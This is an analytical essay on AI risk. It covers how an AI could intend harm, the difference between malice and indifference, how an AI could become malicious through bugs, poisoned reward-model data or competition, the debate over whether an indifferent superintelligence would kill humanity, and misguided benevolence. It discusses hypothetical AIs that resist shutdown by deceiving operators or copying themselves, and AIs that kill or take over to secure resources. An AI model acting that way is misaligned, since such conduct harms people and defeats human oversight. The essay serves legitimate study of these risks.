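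An AI that wants to avoid being switched off might also do so without killing anyone, by locking a door, deceiving its operators or copying itself to another computer. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each option, and an indifferent AI doesn't count deaths as a drawback. The number of people in danger depends on whom the AI sees as an obstacle. That could be a few operators, or everyone, if anybody might someday help to build a rival.

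Harvesting people for atoms doesn't fit neatly into either kind. The AI uses their bodies, but a rock of the same composition would work just as well, so the AI doesn't benefit from the presence of people in particular.

Many philosophers think that using people is worse than eliminating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) says that non-consequentialists, who think that more than outcomes matters morally, typically defend the similar claim that harm is harder to justify when it uses a person. Helen Frowe argues that exploitative killing is especially wrong because it shows an attitude that the victim is a tool for other people's gain. McMahan replies that someone could have that attitude and never act on it. He adds that a person who kills one innocent person to save many may still care about the victim, and might make a substantial sacrifice to make the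 death painless.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives the opposite example. A surgeon would happily cut up one patient to save five others, but doesn't because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove. He regards the patient as a tool, yet he harms nobody as a means. So even in people, a single act is weak evidence of an attitude.

### Intention in a causal graph

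The tests can be made more exact with a graph of causes and effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention using a structural causal influence model, which represents an agent's decision, the events it may affect and the agent's utility, a number for how well things go by the agent's own standards. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The graph has four nodes:

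- D: Bob's decision to start the fire
- I: the insurance payment
- C: the destruction of Alice's car
- U: Bob's utility

Arrows run from D to I, from I to U, and from D to C. No arrow leaves C, because Bob doesn't care about the car.

In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob and he cares about nothing else. Starting the fire gives him 100, and not starting it gives him 0. If the payment were guaranteed, not starting the fire would also give him 100, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed instead, not starting the fire would still give him 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will.

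Ward and colleagues note that this matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes almost certain side effects, so it is closer to the AI Risk Repository's idea of an intentional risk.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that outcome to utility. This condition also covers instrumental goals. Their coffee-fetching robot has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway.

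The definition does not separate ends from means, but the graph can. An end has an arrow going directly into U, whereas a means affects U only through other nodes. A by-product often has no path to U, as with Alice's car. But a path doesn't prove that an agent intends a harm, since an agent that cares a little about people loses some utility when they suffer.

The solar panel example shows why. In the version without poisoned wells, plan A uses farmland and produces 100 units of electricity and 10 of harm, while plan B uses desert and produces 90 units of electricity and no harm. The malicious AI, the indifferent AI and the AI that cares a little all chose plan A. The table shows how each AI would rate plan B if that plan were guaranteed to produce as much electricity as plan A, as much harm, or both.

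| Weight on people's good | Plan A | Plan B | B with A's electricity | B with A's harm | B with both | What the AI intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 | Electricity |
| 0.5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 85 | 95 | Electricity |
| −0.5 | 105 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 105 | Electricity and harm |

For the AIs with weights of 0 and 0.5, plan B would be at least as good as plan A if it produced the same electricity, so they intend the electricity and the harm is a by-product. For the malicious AI, plan B would be at least as good only if it produced both the electricity and the harm. Ward and colleagues' definition lets an agent intend several outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would make the other action as good. The malicious AI therefore intends the harm, even though the electricity alone would have been reason enough to choose plan A. It intends the harm as an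 end, because the suffering raises its rating directly.

A change in circumstances could make the three AIs behave differently. If the desert generated as much electricity as the farmland, the AI with a weight of 0.5 would move to the desert. The indifferent AI would have no preference, and the malicious AI would stay on the farmland.

The graph does not solve the problem of closeness. Suppose that an AI kills its operators to stay switched on. If the graph runs from the decision to the operators' deaths, then to the AI staying on, and then to utility, the AI intends the deaths under the definition. But someone could instead draw a node for "the operators cannot reach the switch" between the decision and the AI staying on, and put the deaths on a side branch. The path to utility would then bypass the deaths, so the AI would not intend them. The definition gives an exact answer only after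 someone has decided which events get their own nodes.

Whether an agent intends a harm also depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues use the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not cause it intentionally. Similarly, an AI that does not foresee a harm can't intend it, even if it strongly wants that kind of harm.

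Because a system's beliefs and goals are hard to read directly, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. In CoinRun, a video game in which the player is meant to collect a coin at the end of each level, researchers trained one agent with the coin always in the same place. When they put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not have been its only reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, passing the test for intending to get the coin.

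The behavioral test exactly matches the original definition only for an ideal agent, which always does what is best for its goals and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Applied to real systems, the test can give strange results. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it translated them. When they added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The added sentence probably made the danger more obvious, but the test, read naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

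### Baumann's typology of suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, or s-risks, into three classes. The classification combines the role harm plays with the agent's attitude towards it. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes suffering that nobody is actively trying to cause. Agential s-risks arise when an agent actively wants to cause harm. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets.

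The incidental class seems to correspond roughly to harm as a by-product, and the agential class to harm as an end, but harm as a means appears in both. The table applies the two schemes to some of Baumann's examples. Here "attitude" means the attitude toward whoever suffers.

| Example | Baumann's class | Attitude | Role of the suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap animal farming | Incidental | Indifference or too little care | By-product |
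| Painful signals that help artificial minds learn | Incidental | Indifference or too little care | Means |
| Experiments and simulations run for information | Incidental | Indifference or too little care | Means or by-product |
| Sadism or hatred | Agential | Malice | End |
| Threats in a conflict | Agential | Open | Means |

If artificial minds learn faster because a signal hurts, the pain is a means. An AI that simulates people to predict their decisions may need to run the simulated minds but not need them to suffer, in which case any suffering is a by-product. But if the simulation is meant to show how people behave in pain, the suffering is a means.

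Baumann also counts the suffering of sentient artificial characters in violent entertainment as incidental. The test for an end supports this if the audience would enjoy the show just as much with characters that felt nothing, since the suffering is then a by-product. Viewers who would feel cheated by such characters want the suffering itself and belong with the sadists in the agential class.

Threats belong to the agential class because the agent deliberately sets out to cause suffering, or at least to make others expect it. But someone who makes a threat may only want to force the other side to yield, and may not care about the victims. The suffering is then a means, as it is in the painful training of artificial minds, which Baumann puts in the incidental class.

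The typology therefore combines the two schemes. Baumann separates incidental from agential risks by whether anyone is trying to cause suffering, which mostly concerns the role the suffering plays. He then describes the agents behind incidental risks by their attitude. They are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the necessary sacrifices. His stated aim was to sort risks by the mechanism that produces the suffering, which did not require him to separate role from attitude.

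His incidental class does include an AI that cares about people but not enough, such as the one with a weight of 0.5 in the solar panel example. The attitude scheme handles such an AI badly.

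## Malice and indifference: whether a dangerous AI must wish us ill

Most writers on AI risk think the danger comes from indifference and that malice is a distraction. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, drew this conclusion from almost a decade of research on the superintelligence debate. He found that nearly all serious accounts reject the robot uprising of films like *The Terminator*, because they consider it anthropomorphic to expect a machine to become hostile by itself. He concluded both that malice is very unlikely and that an AI without malice could still be catastrophic. Someone could accept the second claim and still worry about malice.

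### Hostility, retaliation and spite

Instrumental hostility can look exactly like malice while it lasts, but it gives an AI no reason to hurt people who aren't in its way or to make anyone's death painful.

Retaliation can come from malice or indifference. Suppose a company tries and fails to shut down an AI, and the AI responds by cutting off electricity to the company's home city. If the AI only wants to deter other companies, the harm is a means, and the AI would have no reason to cause it if those companies could never find out. If it would cut off the electricity even then, to people who could never threaten it again, it wants them to suffer.

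Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call this second motive vengefulness and treat it as a form of spite. They define an agent as spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it has a final goal of frustrating other agents' preferences. An agent could be spiteful toward everyone or only toward a particular group.

Spite in this sense differs slightly from malice, which concerns how people fare rather than what they prefer. An AI that hides a smoker's cigarettes just to thwart her is spiteful, even if she ends up healthier. The difference usually matters little, because people mostly prefer to fare well. A vengeful AI, like the players in Levine's model, may be malicious toward only some people.

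Malice can also begin as something useful. Macé and colleagues think that people probably became vengeful because revenge deters attacks. But they cite a review of psychological research suggesting that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that deter nobody. A process that favors deterrence can therefore produce an agent that wants to hurt its enemies whether or not this deters anyone. So even if harm was only a means to something else during an AI's training, the AI could come to want harm for its own sake.

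### How an AI could become malicious

The most direct route to a malicious AI is for someone to build one on purpose. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list groups that might try to create a "malevolent" AI, including armies, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and people who want to die. They note that doing the opposite of what safety researchers advise would often produce a dangerous system.

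Few of these groups would want an AI that is malicious in the sense used here. An army wants to win and a corporation wants a monopoly, so an AI that hurt people for its own satisfaction would be a liability. Only the doomsday cult has an obvious reason to make human deaths the AI's final goal. Pistono and Yampolskiy define dangerous AI broadly enough to include systems that are merely neutral to human needs.

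Malicious people could do great harm with an AI that merely obeys them. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on traits such as sadism and psychopathy, argues that there would be a real risk of malevolent behavior even if the people controlling very powerful AI were only as malevolent as the general population. It argues that the actual risk is probably higher, because people who get into positions of power are likely to be more malevolent than average. Most of this risk comes from malicious people rather than malicious AIs.

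An AI could also become malicious by accident, through a sign error in its training objective. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2019, as Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that human raters would like. The training maximized a score of roughly this form:

score = r − βk

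Here r is the rating that a second program, the reward model, predicts people would give the text. k measures how far the model has moved from how it wrote before this training, and β sets how heavily to penalize that change. The penalty keeps the text natural, since a model trained only to raise r may produce strange strings of words that happen to get high predicted ratings.

One night a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which left −r − βk, so the model learned to write natural text that people would rate as badly as possible. Flipping the sign of the whole score would instead have given −r + βk, which favors text unlike anything the original model would write, and the result would probably have been gibberish. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else,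 even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop the process, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

The incident shows that a small mistake can reverse a system's objective while leaving the system competent. It doesn't show that the model was malicious, because the ratings concerned pieces of text rather than people's lives, and nothing suggests that the model had any final goal about how its readers fared.

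A sign error that reverses an AI's goal produces malice only if the original goal refers to people. A paperclip maximizer with its goal reversed would try to get rid of paperclips, and would care as little about people as before. But an AI that wanted people to flourish would, if its goal were reversed, want them to suffer. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that an AI containing an exact description of everything people value differs very little in design from one that minimizes all of it. The entry recommends keeping AI designs far away from any that could lead to outcomes worse than a quick death for everyone. This is awkward for people who want to build a benevolent AI, because a better description of human good would also make the reversed version worse.

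Bad data can have a similar effect without any bug in the code. In October 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reported further training a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. This reversed the reward model's preferences in seven other domains as well. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. This is a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others. A reward model only scores answers, but developers use those scores to train other systems, which could then learn the reversed preferences.

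Competition could also make an AI malicious. Suppose three AIs each earn 10 points in a game, and one of them discovers a move that lowers its own score by 1 point and each of the others' scores by 3, leaving it with 9 points and them with 7. Developers who select for high scores would reject this AI because its score fell, but developers who keep whichever AI comes first would keep it because it now wins instead of tying. Macé and colleagues worry that selecting AIs by relative performance could teach them to want others harmed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises the issue for tournaments in games such as the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other.

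While the competition lasts, an AI that harms its rivals only to win makes the same moves as one that wants them to do badly, so training can't distinguish between the two.

Spite can also benefit an AI by changing what others expect of it. If its opponents believe it would accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, so training could favor an AI that really would. An AI could also learn excessive punishments that it never carries out in training. Suppose a group of AIs all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. None of them betrays another, so the punishments never happen and training never corrects them. Macé and colleagues add that an AI might copy the spite in human examples.

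Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that training puts far less pressure on AIs to become spiteful than evolution put on people. He asks what an AI would gain from spite during training, and expects that AIs would learn to make threats mostly as a means to other goals. This seems right for an AI that learns by solving programming problems on its own, but it is less convincing for one that spends much of its training competing for rank. Even then, its rivals would mostly be other AIs, and its spite would have to extend to people before it endangered them.

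### The argument that indifference is enough

The usual case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on any of these routes. In an often-quoted sentence from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it could find another use for your atoms. He later argued in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, because the AI gives up whatever it could have made from them. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

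Nate Soares of the same institute set out the argument more fully in his 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. It has five premises:

1. The AI gives no weight to people or to any other sentient life.
2. It can achieve its goals better with more matter and energy.
3. It would gain more from using people, other living things and the Sun than it would spend to get at them.
4. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might get in its way.
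5. It has no other reason to keep people alive that outweighs these gains.

If all five are true, a sufficiently powerful AI kills everyone. Soares thinks that the need for resources would be enough by itself, and that the danger of rivals makes the outcome more certain.

Soares argues that an AI could have reason to take the Earth's resources even though space contains vastly more. It could mine asteroids as well, and would still gain from harvesting living things as long as they contain more energy than it takes to collect them. As I recall, he estimates that burning a square meter of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to expand sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. It could also kill people without touching them, by enclosing the Sun and letting the Earth freeze.

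The risk that people will build a rival gives the AI a reason for eliminative harm. Even if people alone could never defeat a superintelligence, another one they built might. Soares argues that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring all of them forever, especially if they tried to evade it. This reason would hold even if people's atoms were useless to the AI.

The economic principle of comparative advantage doesn't show that an AI would keep people alive to trade with them. The principle says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky gives an example in which each of two countries wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes the more productive country 26 hours of work and the other 50. With trade, it takes them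 25 and 45. But the principle assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that people would produce more of what an AI wants with the Earth's sunlight than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but it was not always worth feeding them. Soares notes that the horses people kept after that were kept because some people like horses.

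The AI might also have modest ambitions. If it wanted only a small solar panel in the woods, it would leave nearly everyone alone. Yudkowsky replies that its developers would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can solve very hard problems, and he expects such systems to be persistent in general. One ambitious superintelligence would also be enough to use up the sunlight, however many others were content with less. This reply is stronger as a claim about what companies will build than it would be as a claim about all possible minds.

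### How little care would be enough

The most disputed premise is that the AI would give people no weight. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's total resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable would also slow the AI's expansion, but he thought by closer to a month than a year. A very powerful AI could protect itself from people with a similarly trivial share of its resources.

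Yudkowsky's own figures are compatible with this. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disk of area πr², where r is the Earth's radius. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². With r at 6,400 kilometers and d at 150 million kilometers, the Earth receives r²/4d² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for the Earth would lose only that share of the sunlight.

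The formula U(x) = g(x) + wV(x) shows why such small numbers matter. Suppose g is the share of all available resources that the AI gets to use, and V is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. If sparing people means giving up a share c of those resources, the AI will spare them whenever w is greater than c. On Christiano's estimate of the resources at stake, a weight w of one billionth would be enough, and one trillionth might be. The AI would kill everyone for the resources only if its weight were even smaller.

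Christiano sees little reason to be confident that an AI would be completely indifferent to us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on aims such as preserving the environment, sparing people they mostly don't care about or respecting gods they don't believe in. He suspects that most minds have messy preferences, and sees many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilization that created it. In another exchange with Soares, he pointed out that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. He thinks it would be odd to be very sure that AIs will care a million times less than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

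Christiano argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it. People would ask this even if they were not kind themselves. He is answering the objection that people ask whether AIs will be kind only because people happen to be kind, just as they might ask whether AIs will enjoy music.

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He considered four possible causes and thought pure indifference combined with a wish for resources was the least likely. The most likely was war between powerful AIs, in which a lead of a few days could decide who won. A third cause was that a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to protect itself. The fourth was that an AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival. For example,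 it might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data center, be in a great hurry to colonize space, or dislike people.

Two of these causes increase what an AI must give up or risk to spare people. An AI that has won might need to give up only a billionth of its resources to leave people alone, while one that is losing a war might have to risk everything it has. So an AI that always gave people's interests the same weight could kill people before it was secure and spare them afterwards.

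The dislike that Christiano mentions is a further problem, because if sparing people takes so few resources that a tiny amount of kindness would lead an AI to do it, a tiny amount of malice could lead it to kill them. An AI that gave people's survival a weight of minus one billionth would kill them even if doing so used slightly more resources than it gained. Christiano accepts that an AI might be spiteful, or might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He thinks that people should predict what an AI will do from what it cares about rather than assume that it cares only about resources. His objection therefore challenges Eden's dismissal of malice as much as it gives reason for hope.

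### Is slight care an accident of human history?

Soares replied that his essay was about an AI that is *utterly* indifferent, and that whether an AI would care at all was a separate question. He thinks getting an AI to care slightly is almost as hard as getting it to care fully. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, recorded in the *Transcript*. He argued that a computer that ran Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time would still need all of the software, so writing it would be no easier.

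The comparison is good if the hard part is specifying what it means to care about people, but less good if weak preferences can arise without anyone specifying them. As Christiano points out, nobody designed human kindness, so the fact that engineers can't yet design it in AIs doesn't show that it won't appear.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that human kindness had unusual causes. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares observes that people are good at detecting cheats and others who only pretend to care about them, so pretenders do less well. It therefore helps to care about others in a way they can verify. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky lists about ten such causes. For example, early humans needed to trade favors but weren't clever enough to track them all explicitly, and they used empathy to understand each other. An AI might do these things by calculation and have no use for kindness.

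Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the length of the list. If many separate causes each made people a little kinder, other minds will probably have some causes of their own. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. He finds one of the contrasts with evolution more persuasive. Evolution shaped people while they were not very intelligent, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept shaping them as they became smarter. Developers will keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. But continued training would remove kindness only if kindness lowered an AI's score in training.

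Yudkowsky also makes an analogy with the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. About $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77 but almost certainly won't. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them. Many more things than that are possible, so your chance of being one of them would be small. An AI could likewise have billions of random preferences and none that concern humanity.

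But humanity differs from a random item on the list, because people created the AI, supplied most of what it learned from and dealt with it before it became powerful. Yudkowsky also says that Arnault's wealth matters much less to whether he pays than whether he wants to. This is true if he doesn't want to at all, but if he wants to slightly, his wealth matters a great deal, because $77 is trivial to him and a serious expense to someone poor.

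The better reply is that even if an AI cared slightly about people, its care might not be good for them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They argue that its other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature might still rid it of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise change them to suit its other preferences.

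On the narrower question, the two sides are closer than they seem. In his reply to Christiano on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he didn't count replacing people with an improved imitation as sparing them. The argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone still seems sound if the AI is powerful and ambitious enough. But nobody has shown that an AI's regard for people would almost certainly be below a billionth, and the opposite view rests on a single example, human kindness, so a confident prediction in either direction seems unjustified.

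### Four kinds of indifference

Writers on both sides of this dispute use "indifferent" for four kinds of AI that would behave quite differently: one that gives people no weight, one that gives them too little weight to matter, one that has no concept of people, and one that ignores a risk it knows about.

Soares's argument concerns an AI that gives exactly zero weight to people's welfare. It may understand people very well, and it would need to if it were going to kill them to prevent them from building a rival. Reducing what the AI must give up to spare people would not save them unless it had to give up nothing or they became useful to it. Christiano suggests that people might be useful to an AI, which might, for instance, keep them alive because it expects other powerful beings to reward it for doing so. It would still be indifferent to them, like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI.

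Suppose the solar-power AI from the earlier example gives harm to people a weight of 0.01. Building on farmland does 10 units of harm, which the AI counts as 0.1, so it builds there to gain 10 units of electricity. It would move to the desert if it lost less than 0.1 units of electricity by doing so. People could therefore protect themselves from this AI by making sure it loses very little by leaving them alone, which would not work on an AI with a weight of zero.

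Other systems may not represent people at all. Yudkowsky mentions the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without anything like human passion. Stockfish represents pieces and positions, but not an opponent who can be hurt. A similar system running a power grid might cut off a hospital because it represents only voltages and loads. It could not foresee the deaths, and it would never kill anyone to stop them from switching it off, because it would not represent anyone who could do so. Adding people to its model of the world would let it foresee such harm, but it would avoid the harm only if it also gave people some weight. Otherwise, the addition could make it more dangerous, because it could then identify people as obstacles.

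A reckless AI knows that a plan may hurt people but goes ahead without properly accounting for the risk. It may care about people quite a lot. Suppose an AI weighs harm to people twice as heavily as its own gains, and a plan would gain it 5 units of electricity but has a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, which the AI should count as 10, so by its own standards it should reject the plan. If it treats the 10% chance as zero, it will accept. It would have refused if the harm had been certain, whereas an AI with no regard for people would still have accepted. Giving the reckless AI a greater weight on people's welfare would not help, because any weight multiplied by a risk of zero is still zero.

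## Misguided benevolence: caring about people in the wrong way

If an AI is wrong about what is good for people, caring about them more doesn't help and can make things worse. An AI that gives great weight to a mistaken idea of people's welfare will sacrifice nearly everything else to it, including their actual welfare.

A benevolent AI can go wrong in four main ways. It can measure welfare by the wrong thing, benefit the wrong beings, look after people while denying them control of their own lives, or have good values but false beliefs about the facts.

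### Four errors

The standard example of a wrong measure is the smile maximizer. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic emotional values of more intelligent machines. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

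In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether both belong in a category. Anyone can see that the Mona Lisa is only paint, but many people would still say she is smiling. Suppose an AI learns from pictures of three human smiles, labeled as smiles, and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled as non-smiles. "Human smiles" and "anything in the shape of a smile" both fit these examples. The two categories differ only on pictures such as a molecular smiley face, which the AI has never seen.

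More examples would not by themselves determine which category the AI learns. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so the number of possible images, N, is 2 to the power of 65,536. A category can include or exclude each image, which makes 2^N possible categories. Each labeled image rules out half of those that remain, so a million labeled images would still leave 2^(N − 1,000,000). Which of these the AI learns therefore depends on how it generalizes as well as on its training examples. This count doesn't show that a bad choice is likely, because nearly all of the remaining categories are meaningless jumbles that no practical system would learn.

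Yudkowsky's stronger argument supposes that the AI has exactly Hibbard's own concept of a smile. The AI would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing people would be its only way to get smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it would fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start making copies. Hibbard's reply doesn't answer this argument, because this AI recognizes human smiles perfectly. In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might then mass-produce things resembling programmers who agree that hydrogen atoms are happiness, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

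An AI can also have a good measure of welfare and apply it to the wrong beings. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI whose idea of "humans" is too narrow, covering only white males, or too broad, covering animals, computers and people not yet born. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that values all forms of life nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. If there were a billion nematodes for each person, even an AI that valued one person as much as a million worms would value the worms together a thousand times as much as humanity.

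Turchin and Denkenberger are more hopeful about an AI that cares about every living being on Earth. They think people would probably be fine under its rule, although it might go to war with an AI that cared only about humans. Their hope for people seems justified only if what is best for the other animals leaves enough room for humans.

An AI might favor beings that don't exist yet. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to maximize happiness in the world. The AI destroys all life on Earth and runs computer simulations of happy thoughts, because this is more efficient. If the simulated minds really are happy, the AI has measured happiness correctly, but nearly everyone now alive would say it was wrong to treat people as replaceable by happier minds.

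Protective confinement is harder to describe as a mistake about welfare. Turchin and Denkenberger's example is an AI that keeps people in jail-like conditions to prevent physical injury. Suppose the prisoners are also healthy, entertained and fairly content. If running your own life is part of welfare, the AI's measure of welfare is incomplete. But if welfare is only health and contentment, the AI measures it correctly, and its mistake is to think that nothing else matters. Its V in the formula U(x) = g(x) + wV(x) would then match W exactly, and the attitude scheme would class the jailer as a benevolent AI that has made no error. The scheme therefore has to count self-determination as part of people's good.

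An AI with none of these faults could still do great harm if it were wrong about the facts. Turchin and Denkenberger, for example, describe an AI that kills people to send them to paradise. Suppose it thinks that a year in paradise would be ten times as good as a year of ordinary life. A woman has 40 years left to live, and paradise, if it exists, will last forever whenever she dies, so the AI only has to compare the next 40 years. If an ordinary year counts as 1, leaving her alone is worth 40 and killing her now is worth 400p, where p is the probability the AI gives to paradise existing. The AI kills her if p is above 10%.

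But most people who believe in paradise would never kill anyone to send them there, because they also think killing is wrong. An AI with their values wouldn't do it either, so this AI's values are at fault as well as its beliefs. A clearer case of harm from false beliefs alone is an AI that gives a whole city a drug it wrongly believes is safe, after everyone has agreed to take it.

### Care as a narrow target

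Yudkowsky and Soares think these errors are hard to avoid, which would make them matter more. In their earlier example, an AI does care about people and devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Even if its other preferences didn't distort this one, the phrase has many readings, and they think most of them are bad.

A benevolent but misguided AI might grant any wish that fits within a budget of matter and energy. Humanity would then end as soon as someone wished for its destruction. Even if the AI kept people apart so that they couldn't kill each other, all but the most careful might ruin their own minds or lives with badly chosen wishes. This is the opposite of protective confinement, because people have complete control and no protection from themselves.

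Another AI might satisfy every preference people have now, including wishes for revenge that they might have outgrown in time. A third might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people came to dislike them. Or an AI might decide that human bodies take up too much matter, copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone. The first copies to master their new environment might then rule the rest permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions.

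The argument responds to the hope that a tiny amount of care would be enough. In the formula, that hope is about w, the weight on people's good. An AI with a tiny w gives people a small but pleasant future if V is right, but spends the same resources on something else if V is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI with some human values is not the same as an AI with all of them at a low weight. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the preference for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. The example shows how much one omission could matter, though they don't find it plausible, since engineers who could get everything else right could probably also stop the AI before they had finished.

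A long list of wrong ways to interpret "caring about people" is weaker evidence than it looks. There are also countless wrong ways to interpret a request for a glass of water, and people almost never act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people share a great many values with one another and that an AI might not. The question then becomes which interpretation training would produce, rather than how many there are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current AI systems learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty from human writing very early. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape what the systems want, although an AI can understand a concept perfectly well without being motivated by it.

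Carlsmith's main objection is that only some AIs need exactly the right values. He accepts that if a superintelligence reshaped the whole future to fit slightly wrong values, the result would be close to worthless. But he doesn't think developers should build an AI that acts on its own idea of the good and accepts no correction. He would rather they built AIs that follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power. Such an AI could have quite strange motives and still be safe, as long as it refused to seize power in the situations it actually met. He compares such AIs to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

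The two sides disagree more about whether anyone can achieve this aim than about the aim itself. As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares also think the near-term goal should be an AI that accepts correction, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. In their supplement, they describe an AI's willingness to be corrected as much more important than getting its values right, and as hard to preserve while the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith is more optimistic, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motivations to turn down power. An AI with long-term goals might also look for a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover.

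### Asking people what they want

Christiano answered Soares's version of the narrow-target argument by appealing to ordinary kindness. If you are trying to help some creatures and they strongly dislike the help, he argued, you try something else. Most people would ask the creatures, find out that they didn't want to die, and so not kill them. He allowed that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way that most would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was an unusual feature of utilitarians. He also thought an AI wouldn't need a theory of what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, because attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve some idea of autonomy, and that would be enough to rule out killing everyone.

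Soares replied that people might not object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they could approve of each step in a series and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Suppose an AI offers a man a slightly better mood, then a little less worry about his children, then less again. He agrees every time, but each change makes him less like the man who first agreed, and by the end he doesn't care what happens to his children.

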